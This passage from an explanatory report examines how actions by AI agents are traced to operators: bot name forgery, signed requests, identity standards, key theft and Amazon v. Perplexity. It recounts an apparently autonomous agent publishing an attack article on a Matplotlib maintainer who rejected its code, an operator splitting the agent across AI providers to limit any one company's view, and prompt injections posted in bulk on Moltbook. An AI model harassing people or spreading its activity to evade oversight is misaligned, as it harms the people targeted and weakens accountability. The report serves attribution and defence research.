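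The same gap complicates Li's main check on the method. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, which makes it look irregular whoever controlled it. This could help explain why 87.7% of accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes the difference to mean that people came back first.

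Regular timing doesn't show that the agent chose what to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write a Moltbook agent's instruction files and can use them to order spam or manipulation. The agent would then carry out its owner's campaign on a regular schedule. By the time of that study, Moltbook had some form of agent verification, but people had got past it to post spam and prompt injections in bulk. Other agents read those posts, so a stranger's post might have prompted a harmful act by one of them.

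### An article with an unknown author

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account, which also went by "MJ Rathbun", then published an article attacking him by name. Willison (2026) thought the account was running on OpenClaw, partly because of the crab and lobster emoji in its profile. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent".

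In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers it obvious that an AI wrote and uploaded the article, and asks whether a person told it to. He and a reader collected the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. Shambaugh sees this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

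The record makes it very unlikely that one person was typing throughout. But it is weak evidence of who was responsible for the article, because the operator could have ordered it with a single message eight hours in, and the agent could then have carried on alone.

Shambaugh also had to prepare for false confessions. He asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing the person's name, although someone who had stolen the account could also pass the test.

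The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published. Day-to-day messages to the agent were supposedly as short as "Respond how you want." However, the operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

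Shambaugh believes the article was unplanned. This is plausible because the agent's personality file included instructions not to stand down and to push back when necessary. But the file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, so the published version doesn't show who wrote each line. The file's edit history might show this, and Shambaugh had asked to see it.

The AI companies' logs would be less useful than usual here, because the operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. An investigator would have to get records from each company and piece them together without knowing the customer's name.

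Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the article, because harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the next victim, but the distinction matters a great deal for blame, since ordering an attack on somebody is worse than failing to supervise an agent.

### Counting by name

Mistakes about who sent individual requests add up in traffic statistics. Pogorelec reports 414,210 forged sign-in visits at the online marketplace and, in a separate sample, 281,627 genuine agent visits. An analyst who combined the two and sorted them by name would count 695,837 "agent" visits, 60% of them forged. Only about one genuine visit in seven went beyond reading and comparing. In the combined count, the share would be about 65%, and most agent visits would seem to be sign-ins.

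Any report that counts visits by user agent string across many sites combines samples like these two whenever one of the sites is under attack. Nobody would combine these two on purpose, since one comes from a single attacked site.

Counts by name also miss genuine agents that use a browser's name. The 16 requests in DataDome's test would not count towards Grok's total. At the telecom carrier where a personal agent presented itself as a desktop browser, the agent's transactions would count as human. Pogorelec adds that this agent completed multi-factor authentication, which typically involves a code sent to the customer. The customers were therefore probably cooperating, and their passwords were probably not stolen.

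### Two opposite errors

A site that trusts the names that bots give will sometimes blame an operator for what an impostor did. Anyone who went only by the names in GreyNoise's sensor logs would conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were all looking for passwords.

This error is easy to make even when forgery is rare. Suppose a site gets a million requests in a bot's name and 2.4% are forged, the highest rate DataDome found for any agent. That makes 24,000 forged requests and 976,000 genuine ones. If all the forged requests are harmful, along with one in a thousand of the genuine ones, then impostors sent 24,000 of the 24,976 harmful requests, or 96%. If only one in a hundred forged requests is harmful, the impostors' share falls to 20% (240 of 1,216). The site can therefore tell little from the overall forgery rate about who sent a particular harmful request, and has to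 check that request.

The opposite error is to let an operator blame impostors for its own conduct. An operator can always deny that the traffic was its own, and sometimes the denial is true.

A dispute between Reddit and Anthropic shows how hard it can be to establish who sent a crawler. In July 2024, Anthropic said that Reddit had been on its block list for web crawling since mid-May. In a lawsuit filed in June 2025, Reddit alleged that its logs showed more than 100,000 later visits from Anthropic's bots, according to PPC Land. If Reddit identified those bots by name alone, some of the visits could have come from impostors. Anthropic did not yet publish its crawlers' addresses, so outsiders had no list against which to check either company's account. When an operator publishes no such list, false accusations and false denials are both hard to disprove.

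Signatures only partly solve this problem. If an operator announces that it signs every request, it can reasonably disown an unsigned request in its name. But a dishonest operator could make the same announcement and send its embarrassing requests unsigned, under a browser's name or even its own. Catching it would take evidence that doesn't depend on how requests are labeled, such as Cloudflare's unlisted domains or the planted text that Seiden and colleagues traced into chatbots' answers.

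A valid signature is more useful when an operator falsely denies sending a request. A site that expects a dispute should save the complete signed request and a copy of the operator's key directory from that day. The operator would then have to claim that somebody replayed a signature or stole the key, not just that somebody used its name. The site can test a replay claim by checking which parts of the request the signature covered and whether the nonce had appeared before. A theft claim is harder to test, but it is much more believable if the operator had removed the key from its directory before the complaint arrived.

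## Rules that hold agents accountable through their identity

Web Bot Auth lets an operator prove that a request is its own, but it doesn't require anyone to sign requests or determine who is responsible when a signed request does harm. Several researchers and standards bodies want to give every agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or company. Such rules would work well when the people behind an agent are honest or easy to find, but they would be much less effective against impostors, who can use someone else's name, abandon a name, steal a key, or give no name.

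### What an identity can be attached to

Much of this idea comes from Chan and colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who is using an agent, where and why. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator could look up the particular agent involved in an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the proposal to shared systems that tie actions to agents and their users and help remedy harm.

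*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes that an agent carry proof of which user authorized it and what that user allowed. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. A later report for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), describes how far current practice is from this. Agents often act under the user's own login, so the service can't tell the two apart. The report recommends "on-behalf-of" arrangements, in which the service can identify both the user and the agent.

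Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and their gaps, distinguish four kinds of identity:

| Identity | What it refers to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | Which of many copies acted |
| Agent | One configuration, with its instructions and tools | Whether someone has tampered with the instructions or stolen the credentials |
| Workload | One running program on a particular machine | What the program will do next |
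| Delegated | The authority that a person or organisation gave the agent | Whether the agent stayed within the spirit of its task |

The model's identity would be almost useless to the hotel with 300 phantom bookings, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. The delegated identity would help most, since it leads to whoever asked for the rooms. Many organisations couldn't supply even an agent-level identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the logs which one acted.

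Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, shows in some detail how all this could fit together. The design is mainly for agents that write and publish software, and Ganesan has not yet built a full version. It would work like this:

1. The agent's software asks a service to register it, and the service replies with a nonce.
2. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a key pair for that one service in the computer's security hardware.
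3. The user reads a plain-language "mandate" that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry date. The user signs it with a passkey, the kind of login key that people unlock with a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The service checks the signatures and links the agent's key to the user's account.
5. Before each later action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. For risky actions, such as publishing a software package, the user must approve that exact action, for example on a phone.

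The AI model never holds the key, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. The model also can't choose which site a signature is for.

### Official standards and existing law

Governments have so far mostly described the problem. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the paper names five areas to work on but gives no guidance on implementation. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and its cybersecurity agency lists identity spoofing among the threats to agents.

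Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidance documents and found only WIMSE/SPIFFE ready for use. That system identifies running programs but doesn't determine what they may do. Their survey doesn't rate Web Bot Auth.

Laws on AI disclosure mainly protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Otsuka and colleagues list as taking effect in August 2026, includes a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. A 2018 California law makes it illegal to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law fits a program that requests a page from a server well, because the program isn't obviously talking to a person. Otsuka and colleagues add that the US has no federal law on AI identity, and that no jurisdiction has worked out who is liable for an autonomous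 agent's acts.

A legislature could fill this gap by requiring agents to identify themselves and holding the named party responsible. But impostors would give another party's name, as they already do in the user agent string.

### Framing an operator

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents use request headers to declare who they are, which human they represent, and what they intend to do. In return, sites would give the agent the same access as that human. The paper compares these headers to the user agent string, and they have the same weakness. Unless the site verifies them, an impostor can use them to name a particular customer as well as a company, and a rule that penalised the named party would punish the victim of the impersonation.

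The usual remedy is to tie the record of an agent's actions to a key that outsiders don't have. Ganesan's authenticator signs a record of every action and links the records with hashes. If *r*ₙ is the record of action *n* and *H* is a hash function, it computes

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

Each hash depends on all the records before it, so if the operator later edits record 3, *h*₃ and every later hash change. Each signed request also carries the latest hash, so the services the agent visits hold copies that the operator can't alter. An operator accused of making the hotel bookings could show its complete chain, and the hotel could compare it with hashes that other sites had received.

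However, the chain covers only actions that went through the authenticator. A dishonest operator could send harmful requests from another program, and the chain would still look complete. So although the chain is good evidence of what an agent did, it is weak evidence that the operator sent no other requests.

Under Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal, the site also signs a receipt for each signed request it serves, and the receipt includes a hash of the request's signature. If the site later accused an operator, the operator could ask for the matching signature, which an impostor without the operator's key could not have made.

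These records take up storage and, more seriously, put privacy at risk. Ganesan's records show which agent acted, on which target, and under which person's mandate, so someone who obtained them could reconstruct much of what that person had done online.

### Starting again under a new name

A verified key does little to hold its owner accountable if the owner can discard it. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes attackers who can register valid identifiers and copy AI models at negligible cost. Such an attacker can return within minutes of being blocked, as a different agent with a clean record.

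Ramil and colleagues bind an agent's key to a hash of its model, measurements of its behaviour, and a responsible human. The model hash can't stop an attacker from returning with a new key, because any number of agents can run the same model. The link to a human matters most, because an attacker can replace a key more easily than a person.

But the design lets people keep the identifiers they already have, including simple decentralized identifiers, which anyone can make from a public key without asking permission. If attackers can make these for their agents for free, they can also make one for the "responsible human", and the chain of accountability would then lead from one throwaway key to another.

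Somebody therefore has to check that the person or company behind the agent exists, for example against a company register or an identity document. This helps only if replacing an identity costs more than the abuser can earn before losing it. Suppose a fraudster makes $5 per false order and a shop blocks each identity after 40 orders. The fraudster earns $200 per identity, so a $10 check still leaves a profit of $190. A $300 check would stop the fraudster at that shop, but it would also stop most students and hobbyists who run harmless bots.

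Ownership checks also create a new target for attackers, because whoever does the checking learns who runs which agents and has to keep that information safe. Determined criminals can get around the checks by using stolen documents or paying someone else to register, though both add to their costs and may leave a trail.

### When the key is stolen

If the law treated every signed request as the key owner's act, it would sometimes blame people whose keys had been stolen. Ganesan describes two large thefts of credentials. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for them. The Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into packages they maintained. Anyone who took the publishing records at face value would have concluded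 that the victims were spreading the worm.

Keeping keys in security hardware prevents this kind of copying. In case a key is copied anyway, Ganesan adds a counter that must rise with every request. Suppose a thief copies the key when the counter is at 41, and the real agent then makes four more requests. The thief's next request carries the number 42, but the service has already received 45, so it revokes the key. If the thief skips ahead to 46, the real agent's next request also carries 46 and triggers the revocation. The thief then gets at least one request through, and the real agent loses its access too.

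An attacker who can't copy a key may still be able to get harmful requests signed with it. Planted text can lead an agent to do something harmful that its mandate permits, and the authenticator will sign the request. Ganesan proposes keeping mandates narrow and asking the user about risky actions. The design also doesn't protect against an attacker with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

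Revoking a stolen credential limits the damage, and Ganesan's design automatically shares revocations between services. Web Bot Auth has no such mechanism. A fast revocation system needs safeguards against false alarms, because anyone who can trigger one can shut down an honest agent.

Governments could also require operators to report stolen keys promptly, so that sites know to distrust requests made with a stolen key before it was removed. However, a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft as soon as somebody complained. Making operators responsible for everything done with a key before they report it stolen would remove that excuse and encourage them to report early. But it would also make a small company responsible for the misuse of a stolen key when it had no way of noticing the theft.

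### Finding the user behind the operator

A signature from a large AI company narrows the search to one operator and perhaps hundreds of millions of users. Signed delegation is meant to close this gap. The agent presents a token from the service where the user logs in, which might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-7f3a",
  "act": {"sub": "https://agent.example"},
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
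  "scope": "book-one-room",
  "exp": 1796126700
}
```

The first line names the user, and the second names the agent acting for that user. The token is valid only at one hotel, for one room, until 12:05 UTC on December 1, 2026. If the login service signs the token and the hotel records that it has been used, the hotel can refuse a second booking with the same token.

The user's name in the example is a pseudonym. In Chowdhury's version, the login service gives each site a different one for the same person, so two hotels can't compare their records to follow one guest. The token also works only for the named operator, so most thieves can't use it. The login service can still identify the user, so a court could ask it to do so. Pseudonyms are a good answer to the fear that every agent will have to carry its user's real name, but users have to trust the login service not to keep or misuse a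 list of the sites their agents visit.

Users also have to grant these permissions. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. A signed approval is poor evidence of what the user wanted if the user never read the request. Broad permissions given in advance would mean fewer interruptions, but they would let a hijacked agent do more.

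Delegation gets harder when agents hand work to other agents. Ganesan's rule is that permissions can only shrink at each step. If a user lets an agent book rooms at two hotels until Friday, that agent may let a second agent check prices at one of the hotels until Thursday, but it may not add a third hotel or extend the deadline. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations. Without one, the last agent in a chain may have valid credentials that nobody can trace back to a user.

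### Agents that declare nothing

All these remedies apply to agents that take part. Chowdhury concedes that a protocol "cannot force a client to sign", and the sample terms.txt file shows how much this can matter. For a folder of articles, it includes these rules:

```
Path: /articles/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.002 USD/request
```

A crawler operator pays $2,000 for a million articles if it signs its requests and discloses that it is collecting training data, but gets the same articles free if it leaves off the signature.

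The site could change `allow` to `challenge`, but this would turn away human readers as well as unsigned scrapers, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. It could instead limit how much anonymous visitors can read. A limit of 60 pages an hour per IP address would hardly bother a person, but a scraper with 10,000 home IP addresses could still collect 600,000 pages an hour. Stricter limits would require people to log in or prove that they are human.

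Chowdhury suggests that websites reserve paid content and subscribers' access for signed requests. This should give an agent that wants to read a newspaper on a subscriber's behalf a reason to sign its requests, but it gives no reason to a scanner looking for passwords or a crawler that only wants public pages.

### Privacy and the open web

Limits on anonymous access would also affect people with good reasons to hide their identity. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a summary of its brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that broad computer-crime liability for automated tools would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Gillmor's imagined Consumer Reports bot is one example.

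Sites may also use an agent's name to protect their business rather than their customers. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, points out that many Amazon searches return "sponsored" products, which sellers have paid to show. An agent can ignore these and rank products by what its user wants. The article describes this as part of a long dispute over whether the site or the user controls what a browser does, and argues that the user should. It adds that Perplexity's Comet isn't the only browser that borrows names, as Chrome's user agent string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari".

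Agents that operate a browser bypass the controls that services built for programs, and South argues that the web will need strong authentication of bots to stay open. The argument is convincing for sites that want agents' business but fear abuse, but a site that doesn't want agents at all would find them easier to block.

The objections are strongest when an agent only reads public pages, and much weaker when it logs in or places an order. A shop already knows which customer is signed in, so learning that an agent is acting for that customer reveals little more about them. Chan and colleagues also thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems can have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. Requiring agents to identify themselves only from login onward would still allow anonymous reading and would cover most of the ways a browsing agent can hurt someone.

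### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's logged-in account. Amazon says in its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, that its Conditions of Use require agents to "transparently identify themselves", and that Comet instead identifies itself as Google Chrome. Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is acting so it can protect customers, since attackers can hijack agents with planted text. This is a fair point, because a shop that knows an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm it.

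According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon had a strong precedent, which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter violated the CFAA. The district judge in Amazon's case applied the same distinction between a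 user's consent and a platform's permission. On March 9, 2026, she ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while the case went on. The order was soon put on hold. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports Perplexity's argument on appeal that an agent shopping for a user does nothing different from a person with a browser.

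The Ninth Circuit largely agreed and vacated the order on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorization. The court found that Comet's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, and that they did so through their own computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals, and courts are supposed to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

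Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the decision weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The case continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the facts then before it, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

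### What the case means for a duty to identify

The Ninth Circuit decided that the user had accessed Amazon, so the hacking claim against Perplexity probably failed whatever name its Comet browser gave. For now, a site in the western states will find it hard to use the CFAA against the maker of an agent that works this way. The court did not decide whether Comet should have identified itself, and it expressly left other claims open, including those based on a site's terms of service for its users.

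Duties in terms of service fall first on the customers who accepted them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. He worries that people who don't check the rules of every service they visit could unknowingly face serious liability. Terms of service also do little to stop impostors. Somebody who tries stolen passwords under the name of a famous agent is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by a shop's terms.

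The ruling may also encourage operators to run their agents on users' computers, where websites find them hardest to recognise. ChatGPT's cloud browser connects from OpenAI's servers and signs its requests, so a court might find that OpenAI, as well as the user, accesses the sites it visits. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as he understands it, supplied ticket-buying software and relayed customers' requests through its own network addresses. He expects courts to examine closely how much an agent's maker helps its users. If courts decide these cases by whether an agent runs on its operator's servers, the agents that are easiest to identify will carry the most legal risk.

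Amazon's dispute with Meta shows another reason for agents not to identify themselves. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing, according to Constantin. But Meta had also refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. If Muse had identified itself on every visit, Amazon could have blocked it sooner. A law that required agents to identify themselves, but let sites refuse them for any reason, would give operators like Meta little reason to comply beyond the fear of getting caught. Lawmakers could offer something in return, such as a rule that shops may not turn away a customer's agent merely for being an agent. Shops would then lose some control over who may sell through them, which Amazon is suing to keep.
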